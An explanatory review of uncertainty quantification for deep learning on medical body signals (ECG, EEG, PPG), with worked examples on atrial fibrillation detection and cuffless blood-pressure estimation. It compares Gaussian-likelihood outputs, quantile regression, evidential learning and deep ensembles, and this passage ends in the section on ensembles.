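# Uncertainty quantification for deep learning on medical time series

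## What it means to attach doubt to a prediction from a body signal

Uncertainty quantification for deep learning on medical time series means estimating how far each output of a neural network may be wrong. A medical time series is a long series of measurements that a sensor takes from a body at regular intervals, and the network turns a stretch of it into a diagnosis or a number. The uncertainty estimate can be a single number, an interval, a set of possible diagnoses or a probability distribution. A clinician can then act on the outputs with low uncertainty and handle the others differently, such as by repeating the recording or ordering another test.

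### The signals and two running tasks

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard hospital version has twelve leads, which are twelve electrical views of the heart, while a Holter monitor is a portable recorder that a patient wears for a day or more. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and doctors use it to find seizures and score sleep stages. The photoplethysmogram (PPG) measures how much of the light shone onto the skin is reflected or passes through, which varies as each heartbeat pushes blood into the tissue. PPG entered clinics in the 1980s through finger clips, and smartwatches now have the same kind of sensor.

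A neurologist needs about two hours to score one night of EEG, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), and nobody is going to look through months of pulse data from a watch. This is why there is interest in using neural networks to read these recordings.

Two tasks will serve as examples throughout. One is detecting atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. More than 33 million people worldwide have been diagnosed with AF, according to *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a European measurement-science project on PPG. AF often comes and goes without symptoms, so a short ECG at the doctor's can easily miss it. Deciding whether a stretch of signal shows AF is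 a classification task because the answer comes from a fixed list, here "AF" or "not AF". On a twelve-lead ECG, a clinician looks for a highly irregular rhythm, for the absence of P waves (the small bump that the upper chambers of the heart produce before each beat) and for the fine f waves that replace them. A PPG signal shows hardly any of that upper-chamber activity, which leaves only the irregular rhythm, and premature beats can also make a pulse irregular.

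The other task is estimating systolic blood pressure (SBP), the peak pressure in the arteries at each heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). This is regression, because the answer is a quantity. Networks often estimate diastolic pressure (DBP), the low point between beats, at the same time. They use only the shape and timing of the pulse waves, without a reading from an arm cuff.

In both tasks the network works on one window at a time, a short stretch of signal of fixed length. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, used 10-second PPG windows for blood pressure and 25-second windows for AF. At 125 and 32 samples a second, these windows contain 1,250 and 800 numbers. A convolutional network, a common choice for such signals, slides short filters along the window. Each filter is a small set of weights,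 which the network multiplies by the samples underneath and adds up. The sum is high wherever the signal resembles the filter's pattern, such as the steep upstroke of a pulse. Further layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so their values depend on longer stretches of signal, such as the gap between two beats. The last layer outputs one number in mmHg for blood pressure, or a score for each class for AF, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

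A training program runs the network on the training set, a collection of windows with known answers, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Researchers hold out a validation set to decide when to stop training and a test set to measure the final network's performance. Some uncertainty methods also need a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training and used to set or correct the uncertainty estimates.

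### Why a good average is not enough

Papers usually grade a network by its average error on the test set. In the blood-pressure experiments of Bench and colleagues, the most accurate network missed systolic blood pressure (SBP) by 8.4 mmHg on average when tested on patients whose other windows it had trained on. That average over 51,720 windows could result from nearly every error being around 8 mmHg, or from most being tiny and a minority reaching 40. It also doesn't indicate whether the error on the current window is likely to be small or large. Quoting 8.4 mmHg as the uncertainty of every reading would treat a clean signal from a resting patient and a ragged one from a loose watch as equally risky.

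Harris and colleagues illustrate why uncertainty matters with a doctor who prescribes a drug whenever a quantity exceeds a limit. With invented numbers, the limit might be a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg and the network's prediction 146. If the true value is equally likely to lie above or below the prediction, the doctor can conclude only that the chance of exceeding 140 is better than even. If the network also gives a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around 146 with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, the interval that should contain the true value with 95% probability runs from about 140 to 152, and the chance that the patient is below the limit is about 2%. With a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the interval runs from 126 to 166 and the chance is 27%, so it would make sense to measure again before prescribing.

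All of this depends on the interval having the right width. Suppose the narrow interval contains the true pressure only 80% of the time. Then the risk of giving the drug unnecessarily is closer to 10% than 2%, and nothing on the screen would alert the doctor. A wrong uncertainty estimate can be worse than none because it encourages the doctor to trust the prediction.

### Where the doubt comes from

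Movement is the most familiar problem. It can make a PPG sensor slip or lose contact with the skin. For the ECG, *Lightweight Deep Learning Architecture for Multi-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Detection* lists mains hum, muscle activity, baseline wander (a slow drift of the whole trace that can come from breathing), and motion artefacts, which are hard to filter out because they often share frequencies with the heartbeat. Movement can cause large errors even in heart rate, a far simpler quantity than blood pressure. *Statistical Analysis of the Reliability of Data Collected with Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) reviews a comparison of wearables with a simultaneous ECG, in which the average heart-rate error during physical activity was 10.2 beats a minute for consumer devices and 15.9 for research-grade ones.

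The labels are doubtful as well. Training treats them as true, but a network that matched faulty labels perfectly would still be wrong about some patients. There are no guidelines for identifying arrhythmias from a PPG signal, so dataset builders record an ECG at the same time and take the label from that, often using an automatic program instead of an expert. Harris and colleagues warn that some of these labels are probably wrong. Experts' labels can be uncertain too. For example, sleep scorers often disagree about exactly when one stage ends and the next begins. De Jong and colleagues describe a case in which a model's confident "errors" on ECGs led researchers to faults in the labels. One person had two arrhythmias, but the label included only one.

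Signals also vary between people and between devices. Arteries stiffen with age, which changes the shape of the pulse wave, and hospitals have different sensors and staff. When the data in use differ from the training data in ways like these, researchers call it distribution shift. A mild form occurs with any new patient, and whether a test can reveal it depends on how researchers divide their data. A shared-patient split tests the network on windows from people who also supplied training windows, while a separate-patient split tests it only on people who are absent from the training data. Bench and colleagues ran both on windows from VitalDB, a collection of recordings from surgical patients with pressures measured by a sensor inside an artery. The lowest average SBP error was 8.4 mmHg with shared patients and 12.3 mmHg with separate ones. Always predicting the median of the training set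 gives an error of 14.9 mmHg, so most of the network's apparent skill in the shared-patient test came from having trained on the same people. The separate-patient test is closer to the situation of a watch used by a new person with no earlier readings.

The last source of doubt is the small number of people behind the data, which is easy to overlook because there are so many windows. The separate-patient test set has 57,600 windows, but they come from 144 people, with 400 windows each. In DeepBeat, the collection of wrist recordings that Bench and colleagues used for AF, the test set has 9,580 windows without AF, from just five people. Windows from one person are similar in rhythm, skin, sensor fit and other ways, so after the first several hundred, another adds little new information. If the network performs poorly on one of those five people, thousands of test results can be wrong together.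 The number of people is therefore a better guide than the number of windows to how much evidence there is about new patients.

### Two kinds of doubt, and what makes an estimate good

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the signal or the label, and it would remain even with unlimited training data and the best possible rule for turning signal windows into predictions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge of that rule, and more or better data could reduce it. De Jong and colleagues classify some artefacts as aleatoric and others as epistemic. They count a disconnected electrode as aleatoric because it destroys the information, and mains hum as epistemic because it only makes the pattern harder to learn. They also count errors caused by new people and new hardware as epistemic.

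The line between aleatoric and epistemic doubt also depends on the choice of input. It is nearly impossible to tell from a watch's PPG signal whether the P waves are missing, so for the watch that doubt is aleatoric, but an ECG would resolve it in seconds. Heavy filtering has a similar effect, since it can make the task easier to learn while removing information that would have helped. Aleatoric doubt is therefore irreducible only for a given signal processed in a given way.

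Telling aleatoric from epistemic doubt would help in deciding what to do next. If the doubt is aleatoric, a second look at the same trace should not help, and the patient needs a new recording or a different test. Epistemic doubt is a reason to ask a clinician or collect more training data. De Jong and colleagues caution that, in classification, current methods do not separate the two well enough to guide these decisions.

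Stated uncertainty can be judged in several ways, whatever its source. One is calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of the windows to which it gives an 80% probability of atrial fibrillation (AF) should really show AF. (Blood-pressure researchers also use "calibration" to mean fitting a device to its wearer.) The corresponding measure for intervals and sets is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true value. A method that issues 95% intervals should have 95% coverage.

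Calibration and coverage are of little use without sharpness, which is the narrowness of the predicted intervals or distributions. About 38% of the DeepBeat windows show AF, so a program that output 38% for every window would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. SBP in the VitalDB windows averages 115 mmHg with a standard deviation of 19, so an interval from 78 to 153 mmHg for every patient would cover roughly 95% of them without using any sensor data. A useful method makes its predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated and maintaining the stated coverage.

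A doctor wants to know about one reading, or a few, but a 95% claim can't be checked against a single reading, because its one true value either lies in the interval or does not. Researchers therefore pool many windows and count how often the intervals contain the true values. Pooled results can look fine while the estimates for a particular group, or for the noisiest windows, are badly off. Bench and colleagues call the property that the clinic needs individual reliability, and note that robust numerical measures of it are lacking.

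### A literature that grew up on images

Most methods for estimating this doubt came from computer vision, and medical researchers also tried them on images first. *Application of uncertainty quantification to artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Seoni, Jahmunah and colleagues, 2023) covers 38 papers on older machine-learning methods and 107 on deep learning from a decade of work. Most concerned medical images, and the reviewers noted that few studies covered physiological signals. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in the first version of their review, likewise described the subject as "only lightly explored" for biosignals.

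Studies seemed scarce partly because of where people looked. De Jong and colleagues searched for signals by name and found 53 papers from before 2024, though these include work on brain–computer interfaces and muscle signals as well as diagnosis, and very few deal with regression. They also discarded 14 papers that used "Bayesian neural network" to mean a way of preventing overfitting and did not estimate uncertainty. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, still found applications concentrated on MRI, CT and X-rays, with limited research on ECG and other sensor data. Broad comparisons on signals are recent. Rahman et al. (2026) published a benchmark for AF detection from Holter recordings. Bench and colleagues tested eight techniques on PPG and criticized earlier studies of medical time series for covering few techniques,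 using few measures of reliability or relying on small datasets.

### Doubt about what?

The methods themselves differ in which doubt they measure. Take again the window for which a network returned 146 mmHg.

One approach has the network output a distribution instead of a single number, for instance a mean pressure of 146 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation describes how much true pressures vary among signal windows like this one. This calculation assumes that the trained network is correct. If the window comes from a kind of patient missing from the training data, the standard deviation won't necessarily grow.

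Ensembles and Bayesian methods account for uncertainty about which network to use. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and chance largely determines which one a training run reaches. Suppose five networks, identical except for their random starting weights, predict 131, 140, 146, 149 and 164 for the same window. Their average is 146, but the prediction depends a good deal on which network was trained. An ensemble uses that disagreement as a measure of doubt. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the weights, update it with the data, and aim to average over all plausible settings, which they can only approximate for large networks. Networks that agree can still be wrong, since networks with the same design and training data can share a mistake. If each network in an ensemble also outputs a distribution, the total uncertainty covers both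 the scatter of outcomes and the choice of network.

Conformal prediction takes the outputs of any network, measures how large the errors were on the calibration set, and sets the width of the intervals so that a chosen share of them, say 95%, will contain the true value. A poor network gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider intervals. The guarantee is called marginal coverage. It controls the procedure's long-run error rate, averaged over all cases, and doesn't apply to any particular window or patient. If one window in five is noisy, a procedure can reach 95% by covering every clean window and only three-quarters of the noisy ones. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases and the new cases together would not change their joint distribution. A hospital can break that assumption by switching to a different sensor.

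## Predicting a whole distribution instead of one answer

Two patients with different blood pressures can produce PPG windows that look the same, because the pulse shape also depends on arterial stiffness, sensor fit and other factors that can't be fully determined from the signal. A network that returns one number per window must be wrong about at least one of these patients. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so more training data won't remove it. The network can instead output a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible answer for one input.

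Predicting a distribution requires only one extra output per quantity and a different loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces). It still takes a single pass through the network, which matters on a watch. It may also account for the largest source of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) trained blood-pressure networks with and without a predicted spread, and in both cases also measured how much several versions of the network disagreed. The networks that predicted a spread gave better uncertainty estimates. Disagreement alone was of little practical use until the researchers corrected it on held-out data.

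### Softmax probabilities

Classification networks already output a distribution. The softmax function turns the class scores, called logits, into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 for AF and 0 for "not AF" become 7.39 and 1, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the patient has AF and 2.13 if not.

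The expected value of this loss is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Suppose 80 of every 100 windows that look alike show AF. A network that outputs 80% for all of them has an average loss of 0.50. Raising the output to 99% increases the loss to 0.93, because the 20 windows without AF then add much more to it, and lowering the output to 60% gives 0.59.

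In practice the training set is finite, and a large network can learn to classify every window in it correctly, including the 20 exceptions. It can then keep lowering the loss by making its scores more extreme. Bench and colleagues warn that cross-entropy can favour overconfident predictions, and their single AF networks were overconfident.

Softmax confidence can still be hard to improve on. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* (Aydoğan and Cantürk, 2026) trained small networks to recognise five hand positions from the electrical activity of one forearm muscle. It tested on each of 83 people in turn, training on the other 82. Accuracy was only 51% (guessing would give 20%), but the gap between softmax confidence and accuracy averaged just 2.4 percentage points. Keeping only the more confident half of each person's windows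 raised accuracy to 68%, and neither an ensemble nor a Bayesian approximation improved on that. Most of the gain came from the resting hand, though, which is easy to recognise. The networks also took nine summary features as input instead of the raw signal, which may have left them less room to memorise their training data.

### The Gaussian likelihood loss

For blood pressure there is no fixed list of answers, so the designer has to choose a shape for the distribution. The common choice is a Gaussian, with one network output for the mean μ and another for the variance σ². Harris and colleagues recommend that the second output be the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance itself positive. For a true pressure *y*, the loss is, up to a constant,

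½ log σ² + (*y* − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises wide distributions. The second penalises errors, but less so when the predicted distribution is wide. For a prediction that is 20 mmHg off, the terms work out as follows:

| Predicted standard deviation (mmHg) | Width term | Error term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.303 | 2.000 | 4.303 |
| 20 | 2.996 | 0.500 | 3.496 |
| 40 | 3.689 | 0.125 | 3.814 |

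For a single window, the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error. The network has to predict the standard deviation before the error is known, so for a group of windows it can't distinguish, it minimizes the loss by outputting their root-mean-square error. No one has to label the windows as noisy or clean, because the network learns the standard deviation from the same pressure readings as the mean.

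If the variance were the same for every window, only the squared error would affect training. Training with squared error therefore treats all windows as equally uncertain.

The formula also shows how training can become unstable. Each window pulls on the predicted mean with a strength equal to its error divided by the predicted variance. For a 20 mmHg error, this pull is 0.2 at a standard deviation of 10 and 0.0125 at 40, which is sixteen times weaker. If the network assigns large variances to difficult windows early on, further training does little to improve its predictions for them. At a standard deviation of 1, the pull is 20, so a single corrupted window can badly disturb the weights. The stopping rule also matters. Bench and colleagues used the full validation loss, which takes the width into account, to decide when to stop training. Moulaeifard and colleagues kept the version with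 the lowest average validation error, which does not measure the quality of the widths.

### When the bell shape is wrong

Even with a well-chosen width, the Gaussian shape may not fit. Suppose nine windows in ten have errors with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, the tenth has a standard deviation of 25 mmHg, and the network can't tell which is which. The best single Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 9.7 mmHg. Its 95% interval covers 95% of the true values, so a routine coverage check would not reveal a problem. But it implies a 0.2% chance of a dangerous error above 30 mmHg, when the real chance is 2.3%.

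Quantile regression doesn't require choosing a shape for the distribution. The network outputs several quantiles, which are values that the true blood pressure should fall below with a given probability. Bench and colleagues used five levels (2.3%, 15.9%, 50%, 84.1% and 97.7%) for each of the two blood pressures, so their network had ten outputs. The lowest and highest quantiles form an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, and the interval need not be symmetric around the median.

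Training uses the pinball loss, which weights underestimates and overestimates differently. At the 97.7% level, the loss is 0.977 for each mmHg by which the output falls below the true pressure and 0.023 for each mmHg by which it exceeds it. Raising the output by 1 mmHg therefore lowers the loss by 0.977 on every window whose true value lies above the output and raises it by 0.023 on every window whose true value lies below. These changes cancel when 97.7% of the true values lie below the output, which is the definition of the 97.7% quantile.

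The method predicts only the chosen quantiles, so a doctor who wants the probability of exceeding 140 mmHg has to interpolate. The basic loss also trains each level separately and doesn't prevent a lower quantile from coming out above a higher one. Bench and colleagues needed full distributions to compare methods, so they fitted Gaussians to the predicted intervals. The resulting widths were too small where the errors were largest. They suspect that the Gaussian assumption caused this, which would be a fault of the conversion more than of the quantiles. The quantiles also aren't guaranteed to hold on new data, though conformal methods can adjust them with a calibration set.

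### Noise on the scores and a prior on the weights

A classification network can also represent noise separately by outputting a mean score and a variance for each class. A program draws random scores from the corresponding Gaussians, applies softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities. Bench and colleagues used 100 draws and four outputs for AF, two means and two variances.

The earlier mean scores of 2 and 0 give AF a probability of 88% without noise. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the averaged probability falls to about 73%. This lowers the loss for a wrongly labelled window from 2.13 to about 1.3, so the network can reduce the penalty for ambiguous windows by raising their variance. However, scores of 1 and 0 without noise also give 73%. The loss depends only on the averaged probability, so the label alone can't determine whether the scores are noisy or simply closer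 together. The averaged probability may be good, but the variance is not a reliable measure of how noisy the signal was.

The methods so far look for the weights that make the training labels most probable. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation adds a prior belief that the weights are probably small, usually a Gaussian around zero with standard deviation η. This adds θ²/(2η²) to the loss for each weight θ. A weight of 2 adds 2 to the loss when η = 1 but only 0.02 when η = 10, so a wide prior has little effect. The penalty discourages extreme weights and can reduce overfitting. MAP uses Bayesian reasoning but still produces a single network with fixed weights, which is why Bench and colleagues used it as the baseline for their other techniques.

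### What a single network leaves out

Every distribution discussed so far assumes the trained weights are correct. Harris and colleagues therefore classify the uncertainty in these distributions as purely aleatoric. The network also learns its variance output from the training windows, so the variance won't necessarily increase for a pulse wave from an unfamiliar sensor.

A milder form of the problem can arise with new patients, because the network learns its interval widths from its errors on the training patients, which tend to be smaller than its errors on other patients. The effect was modest when Bench and colleagues tested on separate patients: a single network's 68% intervals contained about 65% of the systolic pressures. But those patients came from the same collection of surgical recordings as the training patients, so the result is weak evidence about other hospitals or devices.

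### Evidential learning and its critics

Evidential learning is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty as well, still in one pass. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy et al., 2018) proposed that the network output a distribution over the class probabilities. For AF, this distribution would show how plausible 70%, 80% and 90% each are as the right probability.

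The method uses a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α for each class. The network computes a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class and adds one to obtain α. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. The number of classes divided by the same sum is the vacuity, which is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, AF and no AF, and no evidence for either, both parameters are 1, the predicted probability of AF is 50% and the vacuity is 1. If both parameters are 100, the probability is still 50% but the vacuity is 0.01. The first case is supposed to mean that the network saw no similar windows in training, and the second that it saw many, half of which showed AF. A plain softmax would output 50% in both cases.

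The idea is attractive and adds negligible computation, but each training window is labelled only "AF" or "not AF", with no indication of how well the probability of that label is known. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argued that losses of this kind don't reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the argument to regression and counts, and examined the two main ways of constructing the loss.

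One way to compute the loss is to average over the Dirichlet distribution and then score the averaged probability. Parameters of 8 and 2 give AF a probability of 80%, and so do 80 and 20, so the loss is identical even though the vacuity is 0.2 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. The same ambiguity arises with noisy scores. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 artificial examples, changing only the random starting weights, the predicted Dirichlet parameters varied widely between runs.

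The alternative is to score every possible probability separately and average the scores. This loss does differ between the two settings, but it always falls as the predicted evidence grows. If 80% of similar windows show AF, the expected loss is 0.555 for parameters of 8 and 2, and 0.505 for 80 and 20. It approaches 0.500 as the evidence grows without limit and the distribution shrinks to a single point. This holds however few patients the data come from. In the experiments, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the training set.

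Evidential methods normally prevent this collapse with a penalty that pulls the distribution towards the flat one, in which all parameters are 1. According to *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), the penalty is meant to give high uncertainty to inputs without evidence. The researcher chooses the strength of the penalty, λ, and Jürgens and colleagues show that this choice in effect fixes a total budget of uncertainty for the training data. To measure uncertainty directly, they drew 100 fresh training sets, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded how much the predictions varied. The penalty widened the evidential distributions, but they still differed substantially from this reference, especially where there was no training data.

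Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out which α values the penalised training aims for. They found a mistake in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues but reached a similar conclusion in a different way. For a common group of these losses, the ideal α for each class is 1 plus the true class probability divided by λ. With an 80% chance of AF and λ = 0.01, the parameters should be 81 and 21, and the vacuity about 0.02. With λ = 0.1, they should be 9 and 3, and the vacuity 0.17. The formula doesn't include the number of training windows, although epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as data accumulate. When Shen and colleagues trained on larger and larger sets, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

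This makes choosing λ awkward. *probly* (2026), which describes a software package for uncertainty methods, gives a final penalty strength of 1.0 for one standard image dataset and 0.01 for another. Each setting may well suit its task, but the resulting vacuities are not on a common scale, so a hospital couldn't read a vacuity of 0.1 as a fixed amount of ignorance.

Defenders can fairly reply that many uses need only a ranking. To flag unfamiliar signals, for example, they only need to score higher than familiar ones, and evidential methods have often done well at this with images. Shen and colleagues suggest that these methods work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs and that the Dirichlet distribution is mostly a mathematical convenience. Opinion remains divided. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that the approach is unsuitable for quantifying epistemic uncertainty,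 whereas *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the proofs but still uses the approach as a rough proxy, with a penalty and early stopping to prevent the collapse.

On body signals, even the ranking can fail. In Aydoğan and Cantürk's forearm experiment, keeping the half of each person's windows with the lowest vacuity reduced accuracy from 51% to 40%, while the same procedure with softmax confidence raised it to 68%. Nearly all the evidential confidence scores were above 0.8, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The evidential network's class probabilities scored about as well as the plain network's, which suggests that the problem was the vacuity. This is one experiment with healthy volunteers, but it gives reason to doubt that vacuity is a good way to decide which heart recordings a doctor should check.

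A deeper problem, which changing the penalty wouldn't fix, is that a single trained network contains no information about how differently its training could have turned out. Shen and colleagues propose training many networks on random subsets of the data, measuring how much their predictions vary, and teaching one evidential network to reproduce that variation. In their image tests, this method performed among the best on both unfamiliar and misclassified inputs, and its epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data. The final network still needs only one pass per input, but the researcher has to train all the others first.

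## Training several networks and measuring their disagreement

Researchers build an ensemble by repeating the training, which directly shows how much the result could have varied. If the networks disagree widely on a new window, the training data do not determine the answer for that window.

### Equally good networks, different predictions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many exact solutions. Which of these networks training returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights.

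D'Amour and colleagues compared networks that differed only in such details on stress tests, which use data chosen to probe a specific weakness, such as poor performance on a subgroup of patients. In medical imaging, health records and other fields, networks with matching scores on ordinary tests scored differently on the stress tests. This suggests that the training data did not simply point to the wrong answer, because then the networks should all have failed in the same way.

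The same thing happens when networks estimate blood pressure. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained networks with a squared-error loss, using five random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices). On unseen patients from the same surgical collection, the median of the five average errors for systolic pressure was 12.46 mmHg, and the middle half of them spanned 0.07 mmHg. On PPGBP, a set of 2.1-second recordings from people with cardiovascular disease, the median was 19.49 mmHg and the middle half spanned 5.74 mmHg. The errors on the surgical patients did not show which seeds would do well on PPGBP.

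Networks can have the same overall scores but make different predictions for individual patients. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained ensembles of recurrent networks, which process a patient's record step by step. Predictions for individual patients varied significantly across the networks, as did the best decision, but accuracy and calibration over the whole population did not reveal this model uncertainty.

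### The deep ensemble recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed a way to measure this variation. The researcher chooses one architecture and a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy for AF or the Gaussian likelihood for blood pressure. Several copies of the network, five by default, start from different random weights and train separately on the full training set, each with the examples in a different random order. For a new window, the program averages the networks' predictive distributions. The original method also included optional training on slightly altered inputs, which helped only on some datasets.

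Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. A sample as large as the original set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because some are drawn more than once. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their networks worse, and that random initial weights and random ordering of the data produced enough variety. Bench and colleagues classify ensembling as a heuristic, although it can also be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference.

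For AF, the ensemble's output is the average of its networks' probabilities. Suppose five networks give one window probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and all give another window 50%. Both averages are 50%, but the networks disagree only about the first window. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged probability minus the average entropy of the networks' individual probabilities. Entropy is 1 bit when two classes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The disagreement is therefore 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits for the first window and 0 for the second.

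### Adding up the variance

For blood pressure, each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The law of total variance gives the variance of the combined distribution:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

Suppose five networks return these systolic pressures for one window:

| Network | Mean (mmHg) | Standard deviation (mmHg) | Variance | Squared distance from the ensemble mean |
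|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 122 | 11 | 121 | 1 |
| 3 | 125 | 12 | 144 | 4 |
| 4 | 121 | 11 | 121 | 4 |
| 5 | 129 | 11 | 121 | 36 |
| Average | 123 | | 121.4 | 14 |

The ensemble predicts 123 mmHg. The total variance is 121.4 + 14 = 135.4, so the standard deviation is about 11.6 mmHg. The original method treats the combined distribution as a single Gaussian, which gives a 95% interval from about 100 to 146 mmHg.

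The disagreement has a standard deviation of 3.7 mmHg, but it raises the total only from 11.0 to 11.6 because the total is the square root of the summed variances. These proportions are realistic. When Moulaeifard and colleagues tested their five-network ensemble on new patients from the training collection, the average disagreement was 3.96 mmHg, the average predicted noise was 10.75 and the total was 11.59.

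A network trained with plain squared error outputs no variance, so the variance of an ensemble of such networks comes only from differences between their predictions. In the example, this variance is 14, which gives a "95%" interval from 116 to 130 mmHg. If true pressures vary around 123 with a standard deviation of 11.6, this interval contains only about 47% of them. More training data can make the problem worse. With unlimited data and perfect training, all five networks would predict the average pressure for windows of this shape, so their disagreement would vanish even though patients with identical-looking windows would still have different pressures.

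Real ensembles trained with squared error also understate their uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks this way on the large Year Prediction MSD benchmark, and the ensemble's 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values. In Moulaeifard and colleagues' ensemble, the average standard deviation for systolic pressure was 3.02 mmHg, but the predictions were off by 12.18 mmHg on average.

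Adding more networks doesn't make up for leaving out the noise variance. On a house-price benchmark, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues scored the predicted distributions with the log loss, where lower is better. Five networks trained on squared error scored 17.3, and ten scored 10.6. A single network that predicted its own variance scored 2.55, and five of those scored 2.41. One exception was a ship-engine dataset with so little noise that prediction errors were close to zero, whereas errors are much larger when estimating blood pressure from a pulse signal.

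### How many networks, and what they cost

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 20.5% for two, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

Suppose the true pressure in the blood-pressure example is 130 mmHg. The five networks' squared errors are 144, 64, 25, 81 and 1, which average 63. The ensemble's prediction of 123 has a squared error of 49. The difference, 14, is exactly the between-network variance, and it would be the same for any true pressure. Averaging therefore removes only the error that comes from differences between the networks. All five predictions here are too low, so their average is too low as well.

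Five networks are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. Suppose that over endless training runs, the predictions for a window would follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. The spread calculated from five runs would then fall between about 1.2 and 6.0 mmHg in 95% of cases, and from ten runs between about 2.1 and 5.5 mmHg. If the predicted noise is 11 mmHg, this hardly affects the total uncertainty, which would still be between about 11.1 and 12.5 mmHg with five runs. But it's a serious weakness if a hospital uses the disagreement alone, for example to flag unfamiliar patients.

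Five networks need five times the computation and storage of one, both in training and in use. Running them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes for ensembles in engineering. Bench and colleagues say that the amount of computation makes it hard to find the best number of networks by experiment. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) ranks deep ensembles among the top methods for estimating uncertainty, but reports criticism of their memory demands and weak theoretical foundations.

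A hospital server may run five networks easily, but a watch has a small battery. Continuous AF monitoring in 25-second windows means 3,456 windows a day, so five networks would make 17,280 passes. In blood-pressure estimation, better accuracy alone would be a poor reason to run five networks. Averaging five of the squared-error networks of Moulaeifard and colleagues lowered the systolic error on new patients from the same collection by only about 0.3 mmHg.

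For devices with little memory, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, which means training one smaller network to reproduce the ensemble's output. But if that network learns only the averaged probability, it will give the same output for five predictions of 50% as for five that range from 10% to 90% and average 50%. It would have to learn the disagreement as a separate output. They also mention ensembles whose members share some of their weights. These need less memory, but sharing may make the members' mistakes more alike.

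### When the networks share a mistake

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters, for which every possible answer was wrong. The networks generally disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit. They agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. In AF detection, networks could similarly agree that a pulse made irregular by premature beats is AF. If an automatic ECG program had labelled such recordings as AF in the training set, all the networks could learn the same error and agree on it confidently.

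Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, criticize current measures of epistemic uncertainty mainly because networks can agree and still be wrong. They created artificial data in which one region had almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. Regularization, a normal part of neural-network training that discourages overly complicated solutions, kept the networks from finding the true curve. The networks all missed it in much the same way, so their disagreement was low where their error was large. The predicted noise was also too high in that region, because the Gaussian loss fits the variance to the whole error, whatever its cause.

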